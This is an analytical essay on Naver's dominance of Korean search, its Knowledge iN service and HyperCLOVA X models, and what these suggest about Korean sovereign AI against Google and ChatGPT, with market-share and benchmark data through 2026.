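# Naver's hold on Korean search as a precedent for Korean sovereign AI

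## How Naver kept Google from leading Korean search

The South Korean internet company Naver took the lead in the country's search market in 2003 and has by most counts held it since, although Google has offered search in Korean since 2000. When Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, returned as chairman of the board in March 2025, he told reporters that in AI the company would "protect diversity with our proprietary technology", as it had for 25 years against companies like Google (KED Global, *Naver to build sovereign AI, says founder Lee after return*, 2025). He also said that Naver had "endured and survived" those years, and called it sad that the world uses only one or two search engines and one or two AIs (Asia Business Daily, *Chairman Lee Hae-jin*). A year earlier, chief executive Choi Soo-yeon had called Naver perhaps the only company in the world to have "survived competition against Google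 and Amazon" (Gordon, *The CEO leading ‘Korea’s Google’ in its battle against Big Tech*, 2024).

A search engine collects web pages, indexes their contents, and answers a query with a ranked list of matches. Naver is also a portal, a site that combines search with its own news, mail, blogs, forums and shopping. A large language model, by contrast, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, runs on such models. Naver launched its current family of large language models, HyperCLOVA X, in August 2023.

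Naver and the Korean press call the effort "sovereign AI". The term usually means AI that a country can build and run with its own data, computing and companies; Jie (2024), in The Korea Herald, adds a domestic workforce and business network. KED Global uses it for AI that fits a nation's values, regulations and culture, and Choi, in Gordon's account, uses it for a model that fits whoever is using it. An American company could train a model that suits Korean users very well, but Korea would not control it. Naver's record in search bears mainly on the first sense, since Lee's claim is that a Korean company can hold its home market against a much larger foreign one.

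At an event in Silicon Valley in June 2025, Lee argued that differentiation comes down to data, even in AI, and that blogs and forums written by users had set Naver apart from Google, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Chairman Lee Haejin*. His claim can be partly checked against the history of the search market.

### The record from 1999 to 2023

Lee turned an internal Samsung project into an independent company, Naver, in 1999. Yahoo and then Daum, a Korean portal, led Korean search in those years, according to the blog posts in Web 2.0 Asia's *8 Articles for 'Knowledge iN'*. In 2000 Naver introduced a results page that combined several kinds of material for one query. On 7 October 2002 it opened Knowledge iN, a service where users answer each other's questions and the answers appear in search results (Naver, 2022). Naver was the leading engine by 2003, according to Zhao and Tse's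 *Competition in Search Engine Market*. It therefore took the lead from Yahoo and Daum, not from Google.

Naver's lead was widest a few years later. A New York Times article, *Crowd's wisdom helps South Korean search engine beat Google and Yahoo* (2007), cited figures from the research company KoreanClick that put Naver at more than 77% of Korean web searches, Daum at 10.8%, Yahoo at 4.4% and Google at 1.7%. Zhao and Tse give Naver 62% and Google 4% for 2010. By September 2023, Naver had 59% and Google 31%, according to Gordon. These figures are only roughly comparable because trackers count different things, and one had already put Google at about 17% in March 2006. More recent figures are also harder to interpret. The tracker InternetTrend put Naver at 64.28% of search in the first half of 2026, according to 유 (2026) in *'AI 검색' 시대에도 네이버는 왜 강해졌나*, but Google's app passed Naver's in monthly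 users that July, according to Nam (2026) in *Google surpasses Naver in monthly active users in Korea for 1st time*.

Google was free to compete throughout. Gordon counts Korea among a handful of countries where domestic search engines beat American ones without government intervention, though government policy affected the market in other ways. Google toured Korean universities by bus in 2005, opened a research lab in the country in 2006 and unveiled an upgraded Korean service in May 2007. Its share rose from under 2% to about 31%, so it was not shut out, even allowing for the difference in trackers. "Defeating" Google can therefore only mean that Naver held the lead.

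### Writing the missing Korean web

Few people outside Korea write Korean, and when Naver began in 1999, there was little Korean text online for it to index. "So we began creating Korean-language text", a spokesman for NHN, the company that then ran Naver, told the New York Times. An analyst quoted in the same article thought Google lacked enough Korean data to satisfy Korean users, however good its search engine was.

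In one exchange the article describes, a 15-year-old in Busan asked for the shortest route from a bus terminal to a fish market. A man who sold lottery tickets from a street kiosk replied with the stations, the right exit, the walking time and a map. Naver stored the answer in its database. When someone later searched for that route, Naver's engine could show the answer next to news and ordinary web pages. Searchers who found what they wanted had a reason to return, and some of those who returned added to the database by asking or answering questions themselves.

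An ordinary search engine finds only what somebody has already published. Knowledge iN filled the gaps that people had asked about. Around the start of 2006, Naver's search chief described this as "extracting knowledge from users' brains" in a magazine profile summarized in Search Engine Watch's *An Internet Search Company Hotter than Google?*. The database then held about 37 million questions and answers, and by mid-2007 it had grown to 70 million entries.

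A small number of posts served a much larger number of searches. In 2007 users typed about 110 million queries a day into Naver and posted about 44,000 questions, or one for every 2,500 queries. Those questions drew about 110,000 answers. The service remained active, and by its twentieth anniversary Naver had counted 300 million questions and 500 million answers.

*Questions in, knowledge in?* (Nam, Ackerman and Adamic, 2009) draws on over 2.6 million question-and-answer pairs from fifteen categories, covering 2002 to 2007, and interviews with 26 users. The most active answerers, who were unpaid, often named altruism, learning and a sense of competence as motives. Points mattered too. An answerer earned 10 points when the asker chose their answer as the best one, and 65,000 points brought the rank of "Superhuman", according to *Walled Gardens of Web* (Kim, 2008), a column by a Korean technology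 entrepreneur. Nam and colleagues found that users who took part more also performed better, which could mean that practice helps or that good answerers stay. Their most important finding for the competition with Google seems to be that participation was highly intermittent. If even keen answerers come and go, a service needs a very large pool of visitors to get questions answered quickly, and Naver had 16 million a day.

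Quality was uneven. Some entries were of doubtful accuracy, and Naver relied on user ratings and on monitors who removed advertising and libel.

Naver had other exclusive or convenient material besides Knowledge iN. In October 2007, the blog Web 2.0 Asia gave a good deal of credit to Naver's news service, which had gathered articles under contract with publishers since about 2000, and to a blog tool with a button for copying other people's posts. Staff also assembled results by hand for popular topics such as a football match. The blogger thought this worked badly for rare queries, such as those about the programming framework Ruby on Rails, but that most users did not mind. This is one blogger's reading, but it fits what NHN said about mixing news, blogs, forums and shopping in its results. Habit presumably helped too, since many people's browsers opened on Naver.

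Page design probably mattered less than accounts of the period suggest. Several writers treat Google's nearly empty Korean page of 2000 as a main cause of its failure, because Koreans were used to busy portals. But Google had moved to a fuller page by 2007 and still had about 4% of the market in 2010.

### What Google could index

The answers gave Naver an edge only to the extent that Google could not show them too. There is good evidence that Google could not in 2007 and 2008. The New York Times article reported that Korean portals kept questions and answers in proprietary databases, which they did not share with each other or with Google. Kim wrote in June 2008 that Naver did not let other search engines index its content, and that its users often could not embed material from elsewhere. He was presumably referring to blogs and forums as well as answers, though he does not discuss each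 service separately.

There is less evidence for the years after that. Zhao and Tse, using market data for 2010, also treat the database as closed, but they rely on the 2007 article for this. The blog Korea Information Society (2013) still called Naver a "walled garden" in May 2013, but that looser phrase could also describe a site that outside engines may crawl but that rarely sends its own users elsewhere. None of these writers gives a date when Naver opened a service to Google. It would be a mistake to assume from the evidence for 2008 that the database was closed throughout the 25 years that Lee counts.

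There is some evidence that access to user-written text affected search engines' market share. When Daum opened its "cafés", forums with up to three million members each, to its own search engine, its share of the search market grew by nearly 30 percent in two years. Daum was making a general push into search at the time, so the forums may not account for all of that growth.

Some of Google's difficulties came from Korean websites rather than from Naver's database. ClickZ's *Why Google Is Not Popular in Korea*, a 2012 trade column written when Google had about 5% of the market, reports that some Korean web-hosting companies blocked Google's crawler to save traffic, often without telling site owners. Many Korean sites also put their text inside images or Flash animations, which made it hard for Google to extract. Google's results had also exposed national identity numbers that careless sites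 left public, which turned site owners against Google. According to the column, Google was much better than Naver at crawling the web, but Korea's open web was small and partly unreadable to crawlers.

### Models of a weaker engine with its own answers

Zhao and Tse put the contest into a formula. The value of each engine to a Korean user is:

Google: (1 − γ)αQg + γβRg|Mp|

Naver: (1 − γ)αQn + γβ(Rn|Mp| + R′n|Mc|)

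Q is the general quality of the site, and R is how well the engine finds relevant pages. Mp stands for the public Korean pages, which both engines can index, and Mc for Naver's closed database; the bars denote size. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much content counts relative to site quality, and α and β are positive constants. Zhao and Tse assume that the two engines are about equally good on public Korean pages and that Naver's site suits Koreans better. That leaves the term with Mc. They argue that Mc soon became far larger than Mp, though they admit they cannot estimate either accurately.

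This formula values every extra page equally, so growth of the public web helps Naver and Google by the same amount and leaves Naver's lead unchanged in absolute terms. Equal value seems wrong for most searches, because someone who has already found directions to a fish market gains little from a second set.

Tse also wrote three papers with Kihoon Kim about this kind of rivalry, in which a weaker ("inferior") engine faces a stronger ("superior") one. *Dynamic search engine competition with a knowledge-sharing service* (Kim and Tse, 2012) models competition over time when only the weaker engine has a question-and-answer service. The service helps the weaker engine's market share more when there is less content online and when searchers' questions are more complex. Kim and Tse generally advise the weaker engine to close its database if it wants market share.

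A simple example, with invented numbers and not taken from Kim and Tse's model, shows why the amount of open content matters so much. Suppose Google finds the answer to 90% of the questions that the open web can answer, and Naver's weaker engine finds 60%. Naver also has a database that answers half of the questions its engine misses. The table gives the number of questions answered out of 100.

| Questions the open web can answer | Google | Naver | Google, if it could also use Naver's database |
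|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 56 | 59 |
| 60 | 54 | 68 | 77 |
| 90 | 81 | 77 | 90.5 |

In the first row, Naver's engine finds 12 answers and the database supplies half of the other 88, for a total of 56 and a lead of 38 over Google. The lead falls to 14 when the open web can answer 60 questions, and Google overtakes once it can answer more than about 83, even though Naver has not got worse at anything. The last column shows the effect of closing the database to Google, which would lead here even in the first row if it had access. A growing database can delay the crossover. If Naver's answers covered 80% of what its engine missed, it would still lead by about 91 to 81 in the last row, so the result depends on how fast the open web and the database grow relative to each other.

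Kim and Tse also ask whether a weaker engine should build an answer service at all or spend the money on better search. Yahoo's experience prompted the question, because Google's share in the United States kept rising even after Yahoo started a successful answer service there in 2005. *Inferior search engine's optimal choice* (Kim and Tse, 2014) assumes that the stronger engine has no answer service and that the weaker one seeks profit. It finds that the weaker engine should introduce the service and keep the database closed if the quality gap is small, but generally does better to improve its search technology if the gap is large.

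*Search engine competition with a knowledge-sharing service* (Kim and Tse, 2014) examines whether a search engine should let its rival use its service's answers. In the model, either engine can run a knowledge-sharing service, and each pursues either profit or market share. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither engine would want to change alone. A stronger engine that wants market share should keep its answers closed, but if it wants profit it may open them, unless there is little information online. A weaker engine that wants market share should open its answers if its technology is far behind. When the web is rich in information, both engines should open their answers if they want profit.

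This seems to contradict the 2012 paper. Part of the difference is that in the earlier model the stronger engine has no answer service of its own to respond with. The rest may be due to how a closed database affects visits, though this is an interpretation and not Kim and Tse's derivation. Closing the database gives people a reason to visit that no rival can offer, which helps share as long as the rest of the engine is good enough for them to stay. If the engine is far behind, few people come and most of the answers go unread, so letting the rival show them may bring in visitors who would never have come otherwise. Profit is a different aim from share, because a company can earn from an answer page whichever engine sent the reader. Where the open web already answers most questions, exclusivity is worth less, so the company loses less by giving it up. Kim and Tse also find that searchers'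 patience matters, as one would expect when answers could take anything from minutes to a day.

For Naver in 2007, most of these conditions favored a closed database. Korean text was scarce, and Google had no comparable Korean service, although Schwartz noted in *Naver, The Google Of South Korea* that a service Google had just announced for Russia might also come to Korea. The quality gap is the uncertain condition. Zhao and Tse assume almost no gap on Korean pages, while the ClickZ column found a wide one in crawling and indexing. Both could be right for the time, since a much better crawler produces only slightly better results when there is little for it to find. If so, users would have noticed a wider gap as the Korean web grew, even if neither company's technology had changed.

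## Korean text as an advantage in building language models

When Lee said that AI, too, comes down to data, he was relying on the same asset that had helped Naver in search. The company holds more than twenty years of Korean text, much of it written by its own users, so its models should know Korean and Korea better than foreign ones do. Naver makes this case most fully in its August 2024 essay *Sovereign AI, a crucial challenge of the AI era*. It says, without citing a source, that 90% of the data in the big technology companies' models is American, and warns that such models will probably overlook or distort other cultures. It argues that a model with strengths in one country's language takes "much less data and fewer GPUs" (the processors that do most AI computing) than a model for many languages. It also argues that language models improve as people use them, which makes a monopoly more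 likely.

Knowledge iN grew with every answer users posted, but the model behind a chatbot normally stays fixed until the company retrains it. Users' conversations improve the model only if the company collects them and learns from them. This also favors whichever company has the most users now, and an archive of old posts does not guarantee a lead in users.

### How Naver builds its models

About two-thirds of the text used to train HyperCLOVA X was not Korean. *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (HyperCLOVA X Team, Naver Cloud, 2024) describes training text split equally among Korean, program code, and other languages, mainly English.

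The tokenizer is more distinctively Korean. This is the part that cuts text into units, or tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single bytes. Naver trained its own, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, to suit the way Korean attaches endings to a stem. Take the question 터미널에서 시장까지 어떻게 가요? ("How do I get from the terminal to the market?"), where 에서 means "from" and 까지 means "to". A tokenizer made for Korean might cut it into eight units:

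터미널 / 에서 / 시장 / 까지 / 어떻게 / 가 / 요 / ?

A tokenizer with only single syllables in its vocabulary would need 15 units, or 17 if it lacked the rarer syllable 떻 and had to encode it as three bytes. These splits are illustrative and don't come from a particular tokenizer. A language model does a round of computation for every unit it writes, so the eight-unit version takes about half the computation. About twice as much Korean also fits within the limit on how much text a model can process at once.

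Naver measured a similar saving. On a sample of 1,000 Korean documents, the tokenizer of its HyperCLOVA X model averaged 676 tokens per document, while the tokenizer of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, averaged 1,420. But Naver's tokenizer needed slightly more tokens than GPT-4's for English and 18% more for code. Rivals can also narrow the gap in Korean. Google's Gemma, which has a larger vocabulary, needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as HyperCLOVA X.

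After this first phase of training, Naver trains HyperCLOVA X on example questions with good answers. It then has people compare alternative answers, trains a second model to predict their preferences, and trains HyperCLOVA X to write answers that the second model scores highly.

*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), from the same team, describes a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Naver trained THINK on about 6 trillion tokens, mainly Korean and English, then another trillion with a larger share of high-quality text. The team compares this with 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 15 trillion for Llama 3, from the American company Meta. It also reports that THINK took far fewer processor hours to train than models of similar size.

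This gives some support to the claim about data and GPUs. But THINK is bilingual, so it does not test a model for one language, and part of the saving came from engineering that would work in any language. In a trial with a smaller model, for example, a network with fewer but wider layers processed 15% more text in the same time. Naver's results table also omits THINK's size, so "similar size" is hard to check. The largest saving the team quotes is for SEED 0.5B, a small model that cost about 39 times less to train than a similar one from Alibaba. Naver achieved this by removing less important parameters from a model and training the resulting smaller model to imitate a larger one.

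### The text Naver holds, and who else may use it

In 2024 Naver's engineers wrote only that their raw data came from "various sources". The THINK team lists "Blog" and "Cafe" (forums), presumably Naver's own services, alongside "Web". The evidence for Knowledge iN is Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, a page on a European Commission site, which names all three services as sources of training text and says that users had consented.

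The filtering results for THINK are probably the best evidence that this archive helps. In a sample, Naver's quality filters kept 19.8% of blog documents, 2.4% of forum documents and 0.27% of ordinary web pages. A blog post was about 70 times as likely as a web page to pass, so a rival with only the open web would have to filter many more documents to find as many usable ones. Naver still found good Korean text especially scarce in education, law, history and cultural sentiment, and used its own models to generate more. A foreign company could do that too, but it would have fewer Korean originals to start from.

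Naver's figures for the size of its advantage are less convincing. Its product page says HyperCLOVA X was trained on 6,500 times more Korean data than GPT-4, but OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data. The Futurium page gives the same multiple for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. That comparison is more plausible, but only if it refers to the Korean part of the data.

Naver also does not own everything it stores, and a contract to show an article in search results does not necessarily allow a company to train a model on it. South Korea's Newspaper Association complained to the Fair Trade Commission that Naver had trained its models on news without permission, according to OECD's *Naver Faces Investigation for Unauthorized AI News Data Usage* (2025). The broadcasters KBS, MBC and SBS sued over similar claims, and Naver replied that its existing content agreements covered the use,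 according to OECD's *Korean Broadcasters Sue Naver Over Alleged Unauthorized AI Training on News Content* (2025). In October 2025 a Naver executive told parliament that the company had changed its terms in May 2023 and no longer used such material without the publishers' consent, as The Asia Business Daily's *Naver* (2025) reports.

Naver restricts other companies' AI crawlers. In July 2026 OpenAI released its first Korean advertisement, in which someone uses ChatGPT to look for a new home. 현 (2026), in *크롤링 막았더니 반쪽짜리 된 챗GPT…'데이터 가치' 논의 불지펴*, tried the same search and found that ChatGPT did not cite Naver's property listings, which many consider the largest in the country. ChatGPT left them out because Naver limits crawling of its property, forum and blog pages. According to an editorial in the same newspaper, Naver does this through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should not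 access on a site.

Since 7 September 2026, Naver's terms have also barred outside developers who use its search results from feeding those results to an AI or training one on them, 유 reported. Naver has limited AI agents that shop for users as well, according to Nam's *Why Naver, Coupang block, Gmarket, SSG embrace AI agent shopping* (2026).

These barriers are imperfect, because a crawler can ignore a robots.txt file, and the file does nothing about copies that a company made earlier. But refusing is becoming easier. In November, 권 (2026) reported in *무차별 인터넷 긁어가기 사라지나…빅테크, AI학습차단 표준도입* that large AI companies are adopting a common standard that lets a site stay in search results while keeping its text out of AI training.

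### Results on Korean tests

KMMLU is a Korean multiple-choice test of 35,030 expert-level questions in 45 fields. About 80% cover general knowledge, including mathematical reasoning, and the other 20% cover Korean matters such as law and geography. Naver's *HyperCLOVA X Outperforms Global AI Leaders in KMMLU Assessment* (February 2024) reports that HyperCLOVA X had a higher average score than OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google's Gemini-Pro. It beat GPT-4 only on the Korean questions, where Naver gives the scores as 55.21% and 54.89%. The difference is about 22 answers out of some 7,000, which could easily be chance.

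The difference was much clearer on HAE-RAE Bench, a test of Korean language and culture. The scores below, in percent, come from the *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report*.

| Type of question | HyperCLOVA X (large version) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan words | 82.3 | 38.5 |
| Standard terms | 86.9 | 43.8 |
| Rare words | 93.1 | 63.7 |
| History | 94.2 | 79.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 81.4 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge | 59.1 | 60.2 |

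GPT-4 could evidently read Korean about as well as Naver's model, but it did worse on particular words and, to a lesser degree, on Korean history. Naver's engineers concluded that a model for one region needs a lot of good text from that region.

A model may not need Naver's archive to do well in Korean, though. EEVE, a 10.8-billion-parameter model developed outside Naver, descends from an English-centered model by the French company Mistral. Its developers added Korean vocabulary and trained it further. EEVE scored 73.3% on the whole test, against 65.6% for GPT-4 and 84.1% for HyperCLOVA X.

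In June 2025 Naver compared THINK with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Alibaba makes Qwen3 and QwQ, and the Korean company LG makes EXAONE Deep. The scores are again in percent.

| Test | THINK | Qwen3 32B | QwQ 32B | EXAONE Deep 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | 69.7 | 63.5 | 54.1 | 53.6 |
| University entrance exam (CSAT) | 83.2 | 81.9 | 84.7 | 69.7 |
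| Medical licensing (KorMedMCQA) | 76.0 | 74.7 | 69.4 | 68.8 |
| Korean linguistics (KoBALT) | 48.9 | 41.4 | 32.4 | 33.0 |
| HAE-RAE Bench | 87.8 | 75.1 | 76.2 | 74.7 |
| Korean culture and language (CLIcK) | 80.1 | 71.1 | 73.6 | 62.2 |

THINK led the next-best model by nearly 12 points on HAE-RAE Bench but by about one point on medical questions, and QwQ beat it on the entrance exam. LG's model scored below Qwen3 on every test here, so having a Korean developer does not guarantee that a model is better at Korean. In the tests it ran itself, Naver limited each model to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which may have held back models that reason at greater length.

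Another test, which included American models, used 206 mathematics and science questions from the entrance exam, given as images. A version of THINK that can process images got 46.4% right, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (40.3%) but behind its o1 (50.9%). With reasoning mode off, THINK's score fell to 21.7%, though its knowledge of Korean was unchanged.

These results support the claim that Naver led models of similar size on Korean vocabulary and culture in mid-2025. They are much weaker evidence of a lead at the end of 2026, because Naver left the largest American models out of the main comparison and all of these models are now at least 17 months old. Any remaining lead is most likely on Korea-specific questions. Naver had no clear lead on general questions in Korean even in 2025.

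### What a model can carry over from other languages

A language model can answer some Korean questions using what it learned from text in other languages, whereas a search engine cannot show a Korean page it cannot reach, however much English text it has indexed. Training adjusts a single set of parameters to predict text in all of the model's languages, and much of what the model learns, such as how to solve an equation, is useful in any of them. The model still needs enough Korean text in its training data to understand the question and write the answer.

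Naver's experiments show this kind of transfer. Its engineers tuned a small version of HyperCLOVA X on 10,000 example instructions. When they translated 50 of the examples into Korean, the model's score for following Korean instructions, measured by overlap with reference answers, rose by nearly 13 points. The model had already been trained on a great deal of Korean text, so the experiment tests instruction-following rather than knowledge of the language.

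In a test described in the THINK report, Naver put the same questions to several models in English and Korean, keeping only questions whose answers do not depend on culture. THINK answered 74.5% correctly in both languages and another 4.5% only in Korean, for a total of 79% in Korean. Qwen3, a Chinese company's model trained at greater expense on many languages, answered 85.5% correctly in Korean, so it was better than Naver's model at answering general questions in the language. Transfer from English to Korean was incomplete for both models. THINK got 12% of the questions right in English but wrong in Korean, and Qwen3 got 8%.

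Naver also relies on transfer. In its 2024 essay, it proposes to help other countries build models that would gain general expertise from English data and outperform other models on each country's own history, society and culture.

### Facts that still need local sources

A defender of Naver's position can reply that facts carry over between languages less readily than skills do. Naver's Korean-focused model, HyperCLOVA X, scored 24% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries in English, against 37% for the largest version of Meta's Llama 2. Naver's engineers attributed the gap to a lack of knowledge about Western culture. A model trained on little Korean text should likewise miss Korean facts, however well it reasons.

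Not all Korean sources belong to Naver. The government publishes Korea's statutes, so any company can train a model on them or have it look them up. Text in dialect is harder to find because people write it mostly in informal posts, and Naver's blogs and forums probably hold a good deal of it.

Recent events are a different problem, because a chatbot has to look up anything that happened after its model was trained, and so depends on access just as a search engine does. ChatGPT could discuss moving house in fluent Korean but had no access to the listings on Naver. For listings, prices and other current local information, closing the database to outsiders can work much as it did with Knowledge iN, as long as the barriers hold and no other site has the same facts. Naver would keep that advantage even if its own service ran on a foreign model.

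## Existing users and services as an advantage in AI

Naver's listings and reviews help it in AI only if people keep coming to Naver for answers, and most Koreans still do. The app tracker Mobile Index counted 46.84 million people who opened Naver's app in July 2026, Nam reported, in a country with about 51 million smartphone users. With one Naver account, they can also shop, book a table and pay. Naver can put AI answers on a page they already open, so it doesn't need to persuade them to install a chatbot.

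### AI inside the search page

In 2025 Naver launched AI Briefing, which puts a summary above the ordinary search results. Users type a query as usual, Naver's engine finds relevant documents, and a HyperCLOVA X model condenses them into a short answer. Summaries appeared on about 20% of queries in the first quarter of 2026, and Naver planned to double that share by the end of the year. For health questions, the summaries draw on sources such as large hospitals and public institutions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Achieves 63% Search Market Share, Dominates as Top Search Engine* (2026).

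AI Tab, which opens from a button in the search box on Naver's home screen, lets people ask a question and then follow up. Naver opened a trial version to paying members on 27 April 2026 and the full version to everyone in late June. The example in Seoul Shinmun's *“내일 8명 예약 가능한 종로 식당 추천해줘” 네이버, 대화형 검색 ‘AI탭’* (2026) is a request for a restaurant in Jongno, a district of Seoul, that can take eight people tomorrow. The answer depends on which restaurants have a free table, and Naver can connect AI Tab directly to its booking service. AI Tab can also use a person's own records. Naver explained in December that someone who asks what they bought recently gets a list of their purchases.

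Early use of AI Tab looks good, though all the figures come from Naver. Financial News' *Naver's search market share tops 80% after AI search boost* (2026) reported that AI Tab had 3 million monthly users within a month of the trial's start, and that people clicked on its shopping and booking suggestions about 25% of the time. *네이버 'AI탭', 흥행가도···이용자 1000만명 돌파* (유, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people had used it by 15 July, though that total presumably includes people who tried it once. The number who went straight from the home screen to AI Tab rose about 30% from October to November. This is slightly better evidence of regular use, but Naver gave only the percentage.

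Naver first tried separate services. The chatbot Clova X and the AI search service Cue: both ran on HyperCLOVA X. Neither drew the response Naver had hoped for, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Year Since HyperClovaX Launch... Naver Search Market Share Declines* (2024). *Naver, Kakao pivot to platform-based AI agents amid global competition* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports that Naver closed both in April 2026 and moved their functions into the newer features. AI Briefing uses the same family of models, so its placement in search probably explains part of the difference. However, the models also improved and people got used to AI between 2023 and 2026, so the comparison is imperfect.

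Other Korean companies have had similar trouble with separate chatbots. Kakao, which runs the messaging service KakaoTalk, closed its Kanana app in October 2026 and is building an assistant into KakaoTalk instead. *생성형 AI '뤼튼' 내년 1월 1일 서비스 종료* (윤, 2026) reports that the startup Wrtn will close its general chatbot on 1 January 2027 to focus on chats with AI characters.

Kakao's case also shows that a foreign model can benefit from a large Korean user base. KakaoTalk has nearly 50 million users in Korea, and a version of ChatGPT offered through it had about 13 million sign-ups by the end of June. Kakao gained an AI service without building the model behind it.

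Naver's next step is an app for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In November chief executive Choi Soo-yeon told investors that the app would connect to Naver's shopping, maps and bookings. She expected Naver to benefit because people trust their Naver accounts and the company keeps data in its own data centers (정, 2026, *네이버 "2조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯물류 자회사 설립*). An agent that buys things needs access to payment and personal records, so trust may matter more here than it did for search.

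### Search shares since 2024

By one tracker's count, Naver has gained ground in search since 2024. By two others, Google is slightly ahead.

| Measure | Period | Naver | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternetTrend, average share | 2024 | 58.14% | 33.00% |
| InternetTrend, average share | 2025 | 62.86% | 29.55% |
| InternetTrend, average share | 1 January to 26 April 2026 | 63.82% | – |
| InternetTrend, average share | 27 April to 17 June 2026 | 66.34% | – |
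| InternetTrend, one day | 24 May 2026 | 81.34% | 14.87% |
| StatCounter, share of referrals | March 2026 | 44.14% | 47.23% |
| Mobile Index, monthly app users | July 2026 | 46.84 million | 47.02 million |

The StatCounter figures are secondhand, from the marketing agency Alphametic's *Global Search Engine Market Share in the Top 15 GDP Nations* (2026). StatCounter has tracking code on more than 1.5 million websites worldwide. When someone reaches one of them from a search engine, it records which engine they used, as *south korea leading search engine domains by referral share* explains. It does not count searches themselves, so a search that ends on a Naver blog or in a Naver shop probably goes unrecorded, and StatCounter may understate how much people use Naver.

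InternetTrend is also a web analytics firm, but neither Asia Business Daily nor Financial News describes the firm's sample. If it too relies on visits to websites, the choice of websites could explain much of the disagreement. In a made-up example, a group of people click through from Naver to 60 pages of Korean shops and clinics and 5 pages of other sites, and from Google to 30 pages of shops and clinics and 40 of other sites. A tracker that covers only the shops and clinics would give Naver 67%, while one that covers all the sites would give Google 52%. If everyone in the group opened both apps during the month, an app tracker would show a tie.

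Mobile Index counts someone who opened Google's app once in July the same as someone who used it every hour, so Naver could still handle far more searches despite Google's lead of about 178,000 users. Google's growth may matter more than its lead. Its app first passed 40 million monthly users in May 2025, while Naver's total has stayed between about 43 and 47 million since January 2023. Nam notes that the data do not show whether Gemini, Google's AI model, caused the rise.

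The app counts also show that Google now has the same kind of advantage as Naver. Its app comes installed on Android phones, which most Koreans use. Its browser, Chrome, had 42.46 million monthly users in July. By default, Chrome sends searches typed in the address bar to Google, which shows its own AI summaries. Google can now put a new AI feature in front of nearly as many Koreans as Naver can, whereas in 2007 it had to attract Koreans who rarely used it.

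### Whether AI Tab raised Naver's share

Naver's search share rose 4.72 percentage points in 2025, before AI Tab existed, and Asia Business Daily's analysts attributed that gain partly to AI Briefing. AI Tab may have helped with the rise from 63.82% to 66.34% that news reports in June credited to it, but Naver's share was already growing.

InternetTrend's figures have also swung by more than 2.5 points without a matching change in Naver's AI. Naver's share rose from 56.11% to 60.70% between the launch of HyperCLOVA X in August 2023 and the end of that year. It then fell from 61.96% on 1 January 2024 to 56.46% on 31 July, although Clova X and Cue: were both running, which makes it harder to credit Naver's AI for the earlier rise.

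A small number of unusual days account for much of the 2026 rise. Financial News reports that after the trial began, Naver's share passed 70% on 14 days. If those days fall within the 52 days covered by the later average, the other 38 averaged less than 65%, at most about a point above the earlier level. The 81.34% share that made headlines was for a single Sunday.

Naver's average share for the whole first half of 2026, 64.28%, adds to the doubt. If InternetTrend calculated all three averages from daily shares in the same way, Naver's share must have been only about 60% over the last 13 days of June, the period in which AI Tab opened to everyone. That period is too short to show that AI Tab hurt Naver's share, but the figure hardly suggests a lasting gain.

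It is also unclear how AI Tab's success would show up in data on website visits. Only paying members could use AI Tab during the trial, and a good AI answer may save people from clicking through to any website. A better test would compare people who had AI Tab with similar people who did not, and measure how often each group returned to Naver. Naver could run this test because it controls who sees the button.

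### Chatbots alongside Naver

A company can hold its share of search while people take more of their questions elsewhere. ChatGPT's app had 18.76 million monthly users in Korea in October 2026, up 43.8% in a year, according to Mobile Index figures reported in *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑* (최, 2026). Users spent an average of 163 minutes a month in ChatGPT, up from 110 a year earlier. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, came second with about 2.1 million users, roughly 15 times its total a year earlier. A-dot, the telecom company SK Telecom's assistant, lost 42.5% of its users over the year, falling to about 1.07 million.

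These figures probably understate total use. Mobile Index leaves out people who use a chatbot in a web browser, and its Gemini count leaves out those who reach it through Google's main app. WiseApp, which estimates use from a panel of smartphone owners, put ChatGPT at 24.7 million users in September, when Mobile Index had it at about 18 million. WiseApp also put Gemini at 9.87 million and Claude at 4.04 million. Both trackers put ChatGPT far ahead of every Korean chatbot app.

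In October, about 91% of ChatGPT's users also used Naver's app (정, 2026, *韓 챗GPT 이용자 10명 중 9명은 네이버도 함께 이용*). The share among all Korean smartphone users is also about 91%, if one divides Mobile Index's July total for Naver by WiseApp's estimate of the number of smartphone users, so the figure does not show that ChatGPT's users are especially loyal to Naver. They are just as likely to use Google, at 91.98% in September (변, 2026, *AI로 묻고 검색으로 확인…챗GPT 이용자 네이버·구글 교차 이용 급증했다*).

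The share of Naver's users who also use ChatGPT rose from 28.3% at the start of 2026 to 36.4% in October. Combined with ChatGPT's own totals, these percentages imply that Naver had about 45 million users at the start of the year and 47 million in October. Millions of people therefore began using ChatGPT alongside Naver, and Naver did not lose users overall.

They may still have replaced some of their searches. Someone who used to ask Naver 100 questions a month, and now asks it 30 and ChatGPT 70, counts as a user of both. Search shares would not show the shift either, because the published shares compare Naver with Google, Bing and Daum. A question that moves to ChatGPT drops out of the total, so Naver could hold 66% of a shrinking number of searches. People in the industry told both newspapers that Koreans check chatbots' answers on search engines and prefer Naver for recent news, shopping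 and other people's experiences. That seems plausible, but counts of app users don't record what people asked or why.

### Advertising next to AI answers

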